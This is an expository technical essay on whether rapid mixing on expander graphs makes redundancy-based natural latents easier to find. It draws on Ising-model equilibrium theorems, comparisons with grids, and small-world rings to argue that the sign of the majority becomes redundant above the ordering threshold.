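# Does rapid mixing on expander graphs make redundancy-based natural latents easier to find?

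## The question and the concepts it needs

A natural latent is a variable that captures what several parts of a system have in common. It is defined by two properties. Each part on its own is enough to work out the variable's value, and anyone who knows that value learns nothing more about one part by looking at another. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is the usual example. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gave the notion its present form, as part of an effort to explain why different people, or people and AI systems, so often end up with the same concepts. The work grew out of an older account of abstraction, in which things far apart affect each other only through a few summary quantities, and those quantities are the ones worth having concepts for. It is unclear how this account applies to a system where nothing is far from anything else.

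Suppose a million voters each favour party A or party B and tend to side with the people they talk to. If they live on a grid of a thousand rows and a thousand columns, and each talks only to the four nearest neighbours, two random voters are about 670 conversations apart. If each voter still has four contacts, but these are chosen at random from the whole population, two random voters are only about twelve conversations apart.

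If abstraction depends on distance, we should expect good summaries on the grid and poor ones in the random network. On the grid, a district in one corner affects a district in the opposite corner only through whatever survives many hundreds of noisy conversations. The random network has no such buffer, so the details of one district may matter to all the others. Wentworth took this view of random graphs in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021). The opposing view is that short distances should help. If opinion can cross the whole population in a dozen steps, any district of moderate size should show which party leads nationally, and a natural latent has to be a fact that every district shows.

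No published text sets out this counter-argument in full. Its parts come from separate fields, including expander graph theory, statistical physics and opinion dynamics, and the steps connecting them are inferences.

### Mediation and redundancy

The system is divided into parts with states X₁, …, Xₙ. In the voter example, each Xᵢ is the list of opinions in one district. A latent Λ is an extra variable that a modeller adds by stating how it depends on the observed parts, perhaps with some randomness. Adding it doesn't change any predictions about the parts.

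Mediation is the condition that the parts are independent of one another given Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Real systems seldom satisfy this exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's true probability and its probability under a simpler model, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Λ mediates to within ε if the divergence between the true joint distribution and the factorised one is at most ε. For two parts, the divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). In the voting example, this is how many bits of information one district still gives about another once Λ is known.

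Redundancy, in the strong sense, is the condition that each part alone determines Λ. The approximate form uses conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing a part:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

If the two parties are equally likely to lead, the identity of the leader carries one bit. A district poll that names the wrong leader one time in a hundred leaves at most about 0.08 bits of entropy about who leads. Wentworth and Lorell show that when redundancy is expressed as a KL divergence, the divergence equals this remaining entropy. The errors in both conditions are therefore in the same units and can be added.

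Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. The complete record of a million opinions mediates perfectly, because nothing remains uncertain once it is known, but no single district determines it. A constant is perfectly redundant but mediates only if the districts are already independent. A natural latent must account for everything the parts share while containing only information that every part has.

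Weak redundancy requires only that Λ still be recoverable after any one part is removed. The unknown bias of a die is weakly redundant over a thousand rolls, because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of it as all thousand, though a single roll gives hardly any information. The usual way to get strong redundancy is to group the observations. If the parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500, each half gives a decent estimate, so the bias is approximately redundant in the strong sense. Grouping also improves the error bounds in Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, which grow with the number of parts. However the rolls are grouped, the groups are independent given the bias. Districts of voters may not be independent in this way if people talk across district lines, and the size of the districts will matter a good deal.

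### Why a natural latent is unique

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if one latent Λ mediates between a set of parts and another latent Λ′ is redundant across the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. The proof is short for the exact case with two parts, X₁ and X₂. Redundancy means that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if it takes a single value for each value of Λ.

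In the approximate version the leaks add up. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the information that the parts still share given Λ, plus whatever X₁ leaves open about Λ′, plus whatever X₂ leaves open:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2ε(redundancy)

An example shows the size of these errors. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Given one batch, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the median of the other, almost all of it from cases where the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Carol's median is the same kind of quantity as "which party leads", and both are hard to determine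 when the split is nearly even.

If two latents are both natural over the same parts, each determines the other, because each is both a mediator and redundant. A natural latent is therefore unique up to relabeling and approximation error. It is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two modellers, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Alice wants a latent that she can compute from Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, which trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent must therefore be redundant as well as mediating. Natural latents meet both conditions, which is why they are of interest in the study of concepts.

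The uniqueness of natural latents does not guarantee that one exists. An exact natural latent over two parts exists only when some equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) holds with certainty and the parts are independent given the shared value. Many distributions don't meet these conditions, even approximately.

In a gas at equilibrium, temperature comes close to being a natural latent. If the container is divided into chunks that are small relative to the whole but still contain very many molecules, each chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Because the gas is at equilibrium, these estimates all agree, which gives redundancy. The chaotic motion of the molecules makes the fine details of different chunks nearly independent given the temperature, which gives mediation, but Wentworth and Lorell expect this only of chunks that are not too close together.

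### Information that survives at a distance

The earlier definition of abstraction relied on distance alone. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the information about a system that is relevant far away has a much lower dimension than the system, and these low-dimensional summaries are the high-level concepts that people use. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of the research programme, attributes this mainly to locality and noise. Because interactions are local, information has to pass through many layers to travel far. Most of it degrades at every layer, and chaos speeds up the loss.

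*The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line, puts the idea into mathematical form. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables given which the variables inside it are independent of those outside. Suppose voters directly influence only the people they talk to. Let M₀ be one voter's opinion, M₁ the opinions of that voter's contacts, M₂ the opinions of everyone exactly two conversations away, and so on. Each ring encloses the previous ones, so any information M₃ contains about M₀ must have passed through M₁ and M₂.

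The information that a ring carries about M₀ never increases from one ring to the next and cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and close to that limit each further ring loses almost nothing. A lemma in Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* shows that two successive layers carry equal information about M₀ exactly when they always imply the same probabilities for M₀. Some function of one layer then equals some function of the next with certainty. In the long run, information is therefore either carried by such exact constraints or lost. For example, if the layers are snapshots of a closed box of gas at successive times, the energy, volume and number of molecules satisfy such constraints, but the positions of individual molecules do not.

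The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many layers, but a weaker result holds for a finite number. The total loss over L steps cannot exceed the information present at the start, so the average step loses at most 1/L of that information. A voter at the centre of the million-voter grid has about 500 complete rings around them, so the average step loses at most 0.2%, which is close to perfect conservation. The bound is much weaker when there are few rings.

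### Expander graphs

The random network of voters is an expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks. Hoory, Linial and Wigderson, in their 2006 survey *Expander Graphs and Their Applications*, define the term for graphs in which every vertex has the same number d of edges. Write |∂S| for the number of edges that lead out of a set of vertices S. The edge expansion of a graph G with n vertices is

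h(G) = the minimum of |∂S| / |S| over all sets S of at most n/2 vertices.

A family of ever larger graphs with the same d is a family of expanders if h(G) stays above some fixed positive number. The grid is not an expander, because a line down the middle cuts off 500,000 voters and crosses only 1,000 links, or 0.002 per voter, and this ratio shrinks as the grid grows. Random graphs typically are expanders, sometimes after minor alterations (Krivelevich, 2022).

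Eigenvalues give an equivalent test. The adjacency matrix of the graph records which vertices share an edge, and its largest eigenvalue is d. Let λ₂ be the second-largest eigenvalue, and λ the largest absolute value among all the eigenvalues except the top one. Dividing the matrix by d gives the random-walk matrix, whose entries are the chances of stepping from one vertex to another, and its spectral gap is 1 − λ/d. (Many texts, including the survey, use the name for d − λ₂ instead.) The link with edge expansion is the inequality

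(d − λ₂)/2 ≤ h(G) ≤ √(2d(d − λ₂)).

In a large random network with four links per voter, λ₂ is close to 2√3, or 3.46. Any group of up to half the voters then has an average of at least 0.268 links per member to voters outside the group. Any bloc of 500,000 therefore has at least 134,000 links to the rest of the population, compared with the 1,000 links across the middle of the grid.

The expander mixing lemma extends this to any two groups S and T. If |E(S, T)| is the number of links from S to T, then

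| |E(S, T)| − d|S||T|/n | ≤ λ√(|S||T|).

The term d|S||T|/n is the expected number of links between the two groups if links were placed at random. The proof expands the groups in the graph's eigenvectors. The top eigenvector contributes exactly this term, and the others together contribute at most λ√(|S||T|). When λ is small, the links are therefore spread almost as evenly as random links would be.

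The lemma guarantees links between two groups of equal size only if each contains more than a fraction λ/d of the population. That fraction is 87 per cent with four contacts per voter and still about 20 per cent with a hundred. For a small group, the lemma instead limits how many links can stay inside the group, so the rest must lead out. It covers only the links between voters, not their opinions.

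Hoory and colleagues use the cap on internal links to show that distances are short. The ball of radius r around a vertex contains every vertex within r steps of it. As long as the ball contains no more than half the vertices, increasing r by one enlarges it by at least a constant factor, so it contains more than half after a number of steps proportional to log n. Two balls that each contain more than half the vertices must overlap, so any two vertices are within about twice that many steps of each other.

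The Telephone Theorem is much less useful on the random network, where a voter has only about a dozen rings around them. Each ring is larger than the last until the population begins to run out. The tenth can contain up to 78,732 voters, compared with 40 on the grid. Over a dozen steps, the counting bound allows an average loss of up to a twelfth of the original information per step, or about 8 per cent. At that rate, the surviving information need not take the form of exact constraints, and a ring of tens of thousands of voters is not a compact summary.

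Growing layers also create what *The Telephone Theorem* calls "the big loophole". Suppose we cut two pieces of string to match the length of an original, each with an independent error of variance σ², then discard the original and repeat the process with each copy. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings. The error in any single string has variance nσ², which grows without limit, but the error in their average always has variance below σ². The layer as a whole therefore keeps a usable record of the original length, although no copying step is exact. Rings on an expander grow in a similar way, so information can survive noise there too. But survival in a whole ring is weaker than redundancy, which requires each part to carry the information by itself.

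Wentworth's evidence on random graphs is mixed. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* he built large networks in which each variable is a weighted sum of a few others plus noise, and counted how many summary variables were needed to carry everything that one neighbourhood reveals about another. In a 50,000-variable network with a flat, map-like layout, neighbourhoods of roughly 110 variables usually needed two to five. He did not expect the method to work well on graphs where distances grow logarithmically with size, but when he tried random ones it worked "surprisingly well". The summaries were larger, at about 10 or 12 variables, and it was "hit-and-miss" whether different distant neighbourhoods needed the same summary. The post gives no further detail on those runs, so they are only weak evidence.

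He also found that weak weights let noise erase everything over a distance, while strong weights leave the whole system with one giant principal component. He regarded the second outcome as a boring and obvious kind of abstraction and tuned his experiments to avoid it. It is the interesting case for the counter-argument, because a single dominant component is much like a national mood.

### Two meanings of mixing

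People often describe expanders as graphs with rapid mixing, and the phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

Graph mixing concerns a walker who moves to a random neighbouring vertex at each step. On an expander, the walker's position soon becomes almost independent of the starting point. *Expander Graphs*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, lists this rapid mixing as one of three ways to define expanders, alongside edge expansion and the spectral gap. Each step multiplies the deviation from a uniform distribution over the vertices, on a suitable measure, by at most λ/d. The walker comes within one per cent of uniform after about 80 steps in the random voter network and after on the order of a million steps on the grid.

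Chain mixing concerns a random process on the opinions, in which each step redraws one randomly chosen voter's opinion from its probabilities given everyone else's. The chain has mixed when the current pattern of opinions no longer carries information about the initial one. It moves among 2^1,000,000 possible patterns of opinion, whereas the walker moves among only a million positions.

Neither kind of mixing implies the other. If voters ignore each other entirely, the chain mixes quickly on any graph, including the grid. If they conform strongly, a population that starts out mostly for A can stay mostly for A for an astronomically long time, even on an expander where the walker needs only 80 steps to mix. Changing how much voters conform doesn't affect graph mixing, because the walker's steps don't depend on opinions.

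*Natural Abstractions* points out, at least informally, that redundant information goes with long chain mixing times, because a fact with copies in many places survives the redrawing of any one of them. Rapid mixing can therefore count in favour of a redundant latent only if it means graph mixing, since rapid chain mixing would be evidence against one.

### The counter-argument and what "easier" could mean

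With these terms in place, the counter-argument runs as follows.

1. On an expander, influence spreads fast: a change at any vertex can reach every other within about log n steps.
2. So every region, unless it is very small, reflects the state of the whole.
3. So the global state, in the sense of a coarse fact such as which party leads, is redundant: H(Λ | Xᵢ) is small for every region.
4. So a natural latent exists and is easy to find.

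These claims are of different kinds. Fast spreading is a property of the graph, provided that "influence" means a path or a random walk. Whether regions reflect the whole depends on the joint distribution of opinions, which depends on how strongly people sway one another as well as on who talks to whom. Redundancy measures how well a region reflects the whole, since a district may lean the same way as the country and still leave much doubt about the country. The conclusion introduces mediation, which isn't in the first three lines, and the word "easy".

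"Easier to find" has at least three senses. The weakest is that a natural latent exists on an expander where a comparable system on a grid has none, or has only a worse one. This means that for some reasonable division of the expander into districts, some variable satisfies both conditions with small errors.

A stronger sense is that the latent is small and stays the same for every choice of parts. The name of the leading party is a single bit, and ideally it would be the natural latent however the voters are divided, whether into two large regions or fifty small ones. The uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it compares latents over one fixed division. Two divisions can have different natural latents, or one can have a natural latent and the other none. Wentworth's trial measured something close to this size and stability by counting summary variables and checking whether the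 same ones reappeared for a different neighbourhood.

"Easier" can also mean requiring less computation. Wentworth notes that computing natural abstractions exactly is #P-hard in general, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult puzzle, and counting them is at least as hard as finding one. This result concerns the worst case, so some families of systems could be easier, and expanders might be one of them. An algorithm given the joint behaviour of a million unlabelled variables must also discover which summary to compute, whereas a pollster who already knows that there are two parties only needs to take a sample and count the votes for each.

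## Equilibrium theorems: when a small region reveals the global majority

The counter-argument works only if the global state can be identified from any region. Probabilists have proved theorems that imply this for one standard model of conforming opinions, provided that people conform strongly enough. The theorems apply only at equilibrium, regardless of how long the population took to reach it.

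### The Ising measure and its threshold

The Ising model began as a model of magnets. Each vertex i of a graph carries a spin xᵢ, equal to +1 or −1, and here +1 will mean a vote for party A and −1 a vote for party B. If nothing outside the network favours either party, a pattern of opinions x has probability

μ(x) = (1/Z) exp(β Σ xᵢxⱼ),

where the sum runs over all links and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Turning an agreeing link into a disagreeing one multiplies the probability by e^(−2β), so a larger β means more conformity. A voter whose contacts include S more supporters of A than of B votes for A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2βS)). With three contacts, two for A and one for B, this is 77 per cent at β = 0.6 and 88 per cent at β = 1.

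Swapping the two parties leaves every probability unchanged, so each leads half the time. The candidate natural latent, the name of the leading party, is now the sign of the total Σxᵢ.

Now suppose that every voter has k contacts and that the network has few short cycles, so the surroundings of a typical voter look like a branching tree. On a tree, the correlation between two voters r steps apart is (tanh β)^r, and each voter has k(k − 1)^(r−1) others at that distance. Their combined influence is therefore proportional to ((k − 1) tanh β)^r, which shrinks with distance when (k − 1) tanh β is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. The critical value of β, where (k − 1) tanh β equals 1, is 0.549 for three contacts and 0.347 for four.

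If we cut the infinite tree off at depth t and force every voter at the edge to support A, the distribution of opinions near the root converges, as t grows, to a limit called the plus measure, ν₊. Forcing the edge to support B gives the minus measure, ν₋. Up to and including the threshold, the two measures are identical because the edge's influence on the root vanishes as t grows. Above the threshold they differ, and the average spin at the root is some m > 0 under ν₊ and −m under ν₋.

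On an expander, influence can reach every node in about log n steps at any β, so the first step of the counter-argument is correct. But this influence is too weak to matter unless (k − 1) tanh β exceeds 1.

### From the tree to the expander

A finite network has no edge to force, and above the threshold the infinite tree has uncountably many equilibrium measures besides ν₊ and ν₋. It is not obvious which of them describes the surroundings of a voter in a large finite network. Montanari, Mossel and Sly, in *The weak limit of Ising models on locally tree-like graphs*, settled this for networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts. They assume that, for any fixed radius, the fraction of vertices whose neighbourhood is exactly a tree tends to one as the network grows. Their main theorem has two parts, both for (k − 1) tanh β > 1:

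1. Around almost every vertex, the distribution of opinions within any fixed radius approaches ½ν₊ + ½ν₋.
2. If the graphs are also expanders, then conditional on A leading overall, the distribution around almost every vertex approaches ν₊.

For the first part, Montanari and colleagues calculate the average agreement between neighbours by differentiating a known formula for log Z with respect to β. The result equals the average agreement under ν₊. They then prove that, among all equilibrium measures on the tree, only ν₊, ν₋ and mixtures of the two have this average agreement, so the local limit must be (1 − q)ν₊ + qν₋. Since the two parties are interchangeable, q is ½. This part of the proof does not use expansion.

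Conditioning on a lead for A removes the symmetry, so q could in principle be anything. If q were positive, a fixed fraction of voters would live in neighbourhoods that lean clearly towards B, even though A leads nationally. Another fixed fraction would live in neighbourhoods that don't, because otherwise A could not be ahead. On an expander, the number of links between these two groups is at least a constant times n. But under both ν₊ and ν₋, if the neighbourhoods are large enough, those of two adjacent voters almost always lean the same way, so very few links can join the groups. This contradicts the expander bound, so q must be zero.

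The same paper gives an example without expansion, in which r identical networks have no links between them. If A leads in the combined population, the probability that A leads in any given network exceeds one half only by an amount of order 1/√r. With 101 networks, it is about 54 per cent. Someone who knew every opinion in one network would still have 0.995 bits of uncertainty about who leads overall, and joining the networks in a cycle with a few links would not help. The first part of the theorem still holds, as on an expander, because each voter's surroundings follow the same even mixture. Without expansion, a region can therefore clearly favour one side without revealing the national result. Expansion rules this out.

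The theorem covers neighbourhoods of fixed size, but each district in the voting example contains a fixed share of the population. A companion result in the same paper covers such districts. If each vertex is assigned any bounded function of the opinions within a fixed radius of it, then on an expander, conditional on A leading, the average of these functions over the whole network is nearly constant. When the function is the voter's own opinion inside a chosen district and zero outside it, this implies that the district's average opinion is close to m with probability tending to one.

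Any district that holds a fixed share of the voters, and was drawn without looking at their opinions, therefore has the same majority as the country. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, H(Λ | Xᵢ) tends to zero for every district, which is strong redundancy. This step is an inference from the theorem of Montanari and colleagues, who do not discuss latents. It establishes only redundancy, and the independence of the districts given the sign needs a separate argument.

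Real social networks are not regular, because people have different numbers of contacts. *Ferromagnetic Ising Measures on Large Locally Tree-Like Graphs* (Basak and Dembo, 2012) extends both parts of the theorem to such networks, with a local tree that is itself random. It also weakens the expansion condition, which has to hold only for groups that make up at least a fixed fraction of the network, because a small isolated pocket can't shift the national balance. Random networks with a given distribution of contacts satisfy this condition with probability tending to one as the network grows, if everyone has at least three contacts and no one has more than some fixed number.

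The extension has one technical gap, because the proof needs the average agreement between neighbours to vary continuously with β, and this average could jump at a countable set of exceptional values. If everyone has at least three contacts, any jumps lie in a known bounded interval above the threshold. In *Fluctuations of the Ising free energy on Erdős-Rényi graphs*, Coja-Oghlan, Kaaser and colleagues (2026) proved that two opposite phases coexist on networks whose links join pairs of vertices chosen uniformly at random, once tanh β exceeds one over the average number of contacts. They suspect that there are no exceptional values but could not prove it.

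Irregularity also makes some voters more informative than others. If the average number of contacts in such a network is four, about 1.8 per cent of voters have no contacts, and their opinions carry no information about the majority. A district made up only of these voters would fail the redundancy condition however large it was.

The situation also changes in the Potts model, where each vertex takes one of q ≥ 3 states instead of two, and a small outside bias can favour one of them. Along a critical line of parameter values, an ordered phase, in which the favoured state dominates, competes with a disordered phase. Du and Zhou (2025), in *Characterizing the limiting critical Potts measures on locally regular-tree-like expander graphs*, proved that on expanders the local limits on this line are mixtures of the two phases. They also constructed expanders that realise any chosen mixing weight.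 If the phase is a property of the whole network, as physicists expect on well-connected graphs, its identity can carry anything from zero to one bit of information, and the amount can differ between two expanders that look alike around almost every vertex.

### An example with three contacts per voter

The average spin m determines how much one voter reveals. For k = 3 it comes from two equations:

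h = 2 atanh(tanh β · tanh h)

m = tanh(3 atanh(tanh β · tanh h))

Here h measures the pull on a voter from two of the three contacts, each of whom is pulled in the same way by two contacts further out. The first equation requires these pulls to be consistent, and its largest solution corresponds to the plus measure. The second equation adds up the pulls of all three contacts.

Both have a closed form. Let t = tanh β and w = t · tanh h. Since tanh(2 atanh w) = 2w/(1 + w²), the first equation becomes w² = 2t − 1, which has a positive solution only if t > ½, the same threshold as before. The second equation becomes m = (3w + w³)/(1 + 3w²).

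At β = 1, t is 0.762, so w is 0.723 and m is 0.992. The leading party has 99.6 per cent of the vote, and guessing the leader from one randomly chosen voter is wrong with probability (1 − m)/2, or 0.4 per cent. Knowing that voter's choice leaves 0.039 bits of uncertainty about the leader. At β = 0.6, m is only 0.685, so the leading party has 84 per cent of the vote and one voter's choice leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty.

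More voters reduce the doubt, and they reduce it fastest if they live far apart. By the companion result, the national average is nearly constant given the sign. Its variance given the sign is the average covariance over all pairs of voters, so a random pair must be nearly uncorrelated given the sign. If we treat scattered voters as independent given the sign, we get the following estimates.

| β | Average spin m | Doubt after one voter (bits) | Scattered voters needed for less than 0.01 bits |
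|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.99 | about 850 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 2 |

In the first row, β is just above the threshold of 0.549. Even there, polling fewer than a thousand people is enough, however large the population. The task quickly becomes easy as β rises, as the second row shows.

Voters who know each other reveal less about the majority than scattered voters do, because their opinions partly repeat one another. At β = 0.6, three scattered voters leave 0.28 bits of uncertainty, but one voter and all three of their contacts leave 0.41 bits. The middle voter adds no information, because under the plus and minus measures the odds depend only on the three contacts' opinions. A connected district therefore needs more members than a scattered sample, but not enormously more. On the tree at β = 0.6, clustering multiplies the variance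 of a district's average by at most about ten, a bound that comes from summing the correlations between one voter and all the others.

### Weak conformity, outside bias and fine detail

Below the threshold, a small region reveals nothing about the majority. The tree then has only one equilibrium measure, and as Montanari and colleagues note, the local limit is the same with or without conditioning on a lead for A. One party still leads, but only by chance. *Annealed Limit Theorems for the Ising Model on Random Regular Graphs* (Can, 2017) proves that the total spin in this range has normally distributed fluctuations of order √n. The theorem uses an "annealed" version of the model, which averages over random networks before normalising the probabilities.

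The extreme case is β = 0, where voters are independent. A region of s voters out of n then carries about s/(2n ln 2) bits about the total, because knowing the region removes a fraction s/n of the total's variance. For a district of 20,000 in a population of a million, this is 0.014 bits. The district carries only about 0.009 bits about the sign of the total, leaving 0.99 bits of uncertainty about who leads. The network is still an expander with the same short distances as before, so the failure comes entirely from the lack of conformity.

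The theorem also relies on exact symmetry between the parties. Suppose a newspaper nudges every voter slightly towards A, which adds a term BΣxᵢ inside the exponential. If B is fixed and positive, the local limit is ν₊ and A wins almost surely. The sign of the majority is then effectively constant, so its redundancy is trivial.

A very small bias is enough for this. It multiplies the odds in favour of A by roughly e^(2Bnm). With a million voters and β = 0.6, a bias of B = one in a million makes party A about four times as likely to win as party B. A bias ten times larger makes the odds nearly a million to one. The sign is a latent worth a full bit only when the outcome for the whole population is open, as when the parties are interchangeable or random early events decide which gets ahead.

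Even when conformity is strong and the parties are symmetric, not everything about the total is redundant. Can proved that above the threshold, the average spin lies within n^(−1/6) of a value ν or of −ν, with probability approaching one half for each. He also showed that the annealed model has the same large-scale limits as the Ising model on a fixed random network, so ν is the m calculated above. The sign therefore also determines the approximate size of the lead, but not the exact vote.

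At β = 0.6, the tree correlations imply that the winner receives about 842,000 of a million votes, with a standard deviation of about 1,200. Once the winner is known, specifying the exact count takes about 12 more bits. On a Gaussian estimate, a district of 20,000 voters scattered at random provides only about 0.14 bits of that information. The redundant variable is therefore "A leads", possibly together with the typical margin, which anyone who knows the model could compute. The exact national total is not a natural latent over the districts, because no single district comes close to determining it.

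### Comparison with grids

So far the evidence shows that the sign is redundant on expanders above the threshold. But expansion makes it "easier" to find, even in the weakest sense, only if a comparable network without expansion does worse. Grids of two or more dimensions make that hard to show because they too have a phase transition, as Coja-Oghlan and colleagues note in their survey of the field.

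The square grid and the random network with four contacts per voter have the same number of links, and exact formulas exist for both. The threshold is β = 0.347 on the random network and, from the formulas of Lars Onsager and C. N. Yang, β = 0.441 on the grid. Between these thresholds, only the random network, which is an expander, has a redundant sign. At β = 0.4, its leading party has about 87 per cent of the vote. The grid has no dominant party at that β, and its correlations fall by a factor of e about every six steps.

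Above both thresholds the advantage nearly disappears. At β = 0.6, the leading party has 98.8 per cent of the vote in the random network and 98.7 per cent on the grid, so a single voter is equally informative in either. Distances are far longer on the grid, but every part of it still reveals which party leads, so the sign does not need short paths to become redundant in the ordered phase.

The two networks do differ in how many links join disagreeing voters when one region favours A and another favours B. Physicists call the boundary between such regions a domain wall. To divide a d-dimensional grid of n voters into two equal halves, a wall must cut roughly n^((d−1)/d) links, which is 1,000 for a million voters in two dimensions and 10,000 in three. On an expander, the number is proportional to n.

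For networks with three contacts per voter, the constant is known fairly well. Béla Bollobás proved that halving almost all such networks of n voters requires cutting more than n/11 links, as reported in *On Vertex Bisection Width of Random d-Regular Graphs* (2022). Monien and Preis proved that every sufficiently large network of this kind can be halved by cutting about n/6 links, and *New Algorithms for Parity-SAT and Its Bounded-Occurrence Versions* (2026) extends their bound to networks with repeated links. Halving a typical network of a million voters therefore requires cutting between about 91,000 and 167,000 links.

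The same contrast holds for smaller regions. A square district of 20,000 voters on the grid has about 570 links to the outside. In the random network with four contacts, the spectral gap guarantees any district of that size at least about 10,500. An entire district that defects to the losing party therefore creates far more disagreeing links on the expander. This should make large errors in the district polls rarer, but at β = 0.6 they are already so rare on the grid that the difference hardly matters for redundancy.

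Whether the sign is redundant depends on both wall length and the number of ways to divide the population, and an expander has many more such ways. Each disagreeing link reduces a division's relative probability by a factor of e^(−2β), so n/11 of them reduce it by a factor of e^(−2βn/11). The number of ways to halve the population is close to 2ⁿ, which at β = 1 grows faster than e^(−2βn/11) shrinks. Most of those divisions cut far more than n/11 links, so a proof has to account for both the number of divisions and how many links each one cuts. The theorem of Montanari and colleagues avoids this count by working with local agreement.

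### Random shortcuts on a ring

The clearest support for the counter-argument comes from a one-dimensional ring. If voters stand in a circle and talk only to the person on either side, a wall crosses only one link, however large the population is. Two walls can switch any stretch of the ring to the other party, and there are about n²/2 places to put them, so walls appear throughout the ring. At β = 1, about 12 per cent of neighbouring pairs disagree, and the ring breaks up into runs that average eight or nine voters. Raising β lengthens the runs, but no finite β produces a national majority that each district can detect.

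Pairing up the population at random gives every voter a third contact, and the resulting network is an expander with probability tending to one. This model is contiguous with the random network with three contacts per voter, meaning that any event whose probability tends to zero in one model also has probability tending to zero in the other. *Cycle factors and renewal theory* (2014) describes this as the first such result for random regular networks. Wormald's general version, quoted in *Maximum edge overlap between independent random regular graphs* (2026), covers networks with three or more contacts per voter. For example, the random network with four contacts per voter is contiguous with a ring that has two random shortcuts per voter.

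The theorem of Montanari and colleagues therefore applies to the ring with shortcuts, and so do the numbers from the worked example. On a plain ring of a million voters with conformity parameter β = 1, observing a district of 20,000 consecutive voters leaves about 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the leading party. Once everyone has a random shortcut, observing two scattered voters at the same β leaves less than 0.01 bits. The shortcuts add links as well as shortening distances, but extra links to nearby voters would not have this effect, because a ring with any fixed number of short-range contacts still has no transition.

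In *On the properties of small-world network models*, Barrat and Weigt (2000) had already separated the two effects by keeping the number of links fixed. They started from a ring in which each voter is linked to the c nearest people on each side, then redirected a fraction p of the links to random members of the population. Their simulations used c = 2 and c = 3 and populations of 500 to 8,000. They found an ordered phase at a finite β for every positive p they tried.

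Their explanation starts with the unmodified ring, where opinions are correlated over blocks whose length ξ grows like e^(c(c+1)β). Each block contains on the order of pξ redirected links. While this number is well below one, most blocks have no distant contacts and the ring behaves as though it were one-dimensional. When it rises above one, blocks begin to influence others throughout the population, and at a somewhat larger β the whole population can order.

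Ordering requires only a few shortcuts. Barrat and Weigt also solved a simplified version of the model with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique for disordered systems. In that version, the critical β for small p is about ln(1/(2cp))/(2c). For c = 2, reducing the number of shortcuts tenfold raises the critical β by only about 0.58. But the original ring links are still needed when p is small. With c = 2, if they are all removed and only the redirected links are kept, no ordering occurs unless p exceeds about 29 per cent, because below that the random links alone do not connect a large share of the population.

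Later work supports the main finding. The review *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) cites simulations by Roy and Bhattacharjee in which the differences between individual networks of this type vanish as the networks grow, so the transition does not depend on a lucky arrangement of shortcuts. *Third-order transitions in Ising and Potts models on Watts–Strogatz small-world networks* (2026) reports simulations in which more rewiring raised the transition temperature, so weaker conformity was enough for order.

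The shortcuts do have to be long. Chatterjee and Sen simulated rings in which the probability of a shortcut of length ℓ falls off as ℓ^(−α). They found a transition at a finite temperature for α between 0 and 2, according to *Spatial Networks* (2010), another review. As α increases, fewer shortcuts connect distant parts of the ring.

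## Mediation: why large regions of an expander stay entangled

The counter-argument leaves out mediation, the other half of the definition of a natural latent. When the latent is the sign of the majority on an expander, small groups of voters satisfy mediation but large groups do not.

### Small regions are nearly independent given the sign

The companion result of Montanari and colleagues, that averages of local functions are nearly constant once we know who leads, also bears on mediation. If fᵢ is a function of the opinions within some fixed radius of voter i, with values between −1 and 1, the variance of the average is itself an average of covariances:

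Var((1/n) Σ fᵢ) = average of Cov(f_I, f_L) over all pairs of voters I and L.

This variance tends to zero given the sign, so the average covariance between two randomly chosen small regions does too.

An average can be small because positive and negative terms cancel. The proof of the theorem rules this out, since it bounds the covariances pair by pair:

1. Two random voters are almost never close. The number of voters within 2r conversations of a given voter stays fixed as the network grows, so the share of pairs that close tends to zero.
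2. For any other pair, let g_I be the expected value of f_I given all opinions more than r conversations from I. The function f_L depends only on opinions in that outer part, so replacing f_I by g_I leaves the covariance unchanged. Its size is then at most the standard deviation of g_I.
3. The outer opinions affect the inner ones only through a ring around I, except when the national vote is almost tied, which is very unlikely. The surroundings of I look like a tree under the plus measure. There, a typical distant ring gives no information about the centre except which party leads, and we already know that. The standard deviation of g_I therefore tends to zero as r grows.

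We can get from covariances to independence by choosing functions that each indicate a particular pattern of opinions. A region of fixed size has finitely many patterns, so if all these covariances tend to zero, the joint distribution of two random regions approaches the product of their separate distributions. The information they share given the sign then tends to zero. We get an approximate natural latent by first making the regions large enough to reveal the sign, then making the network large enough that the regions are nearly independent given the sign. This last inference goes beyond the paper, but it is the best support so far for the counter-argument.

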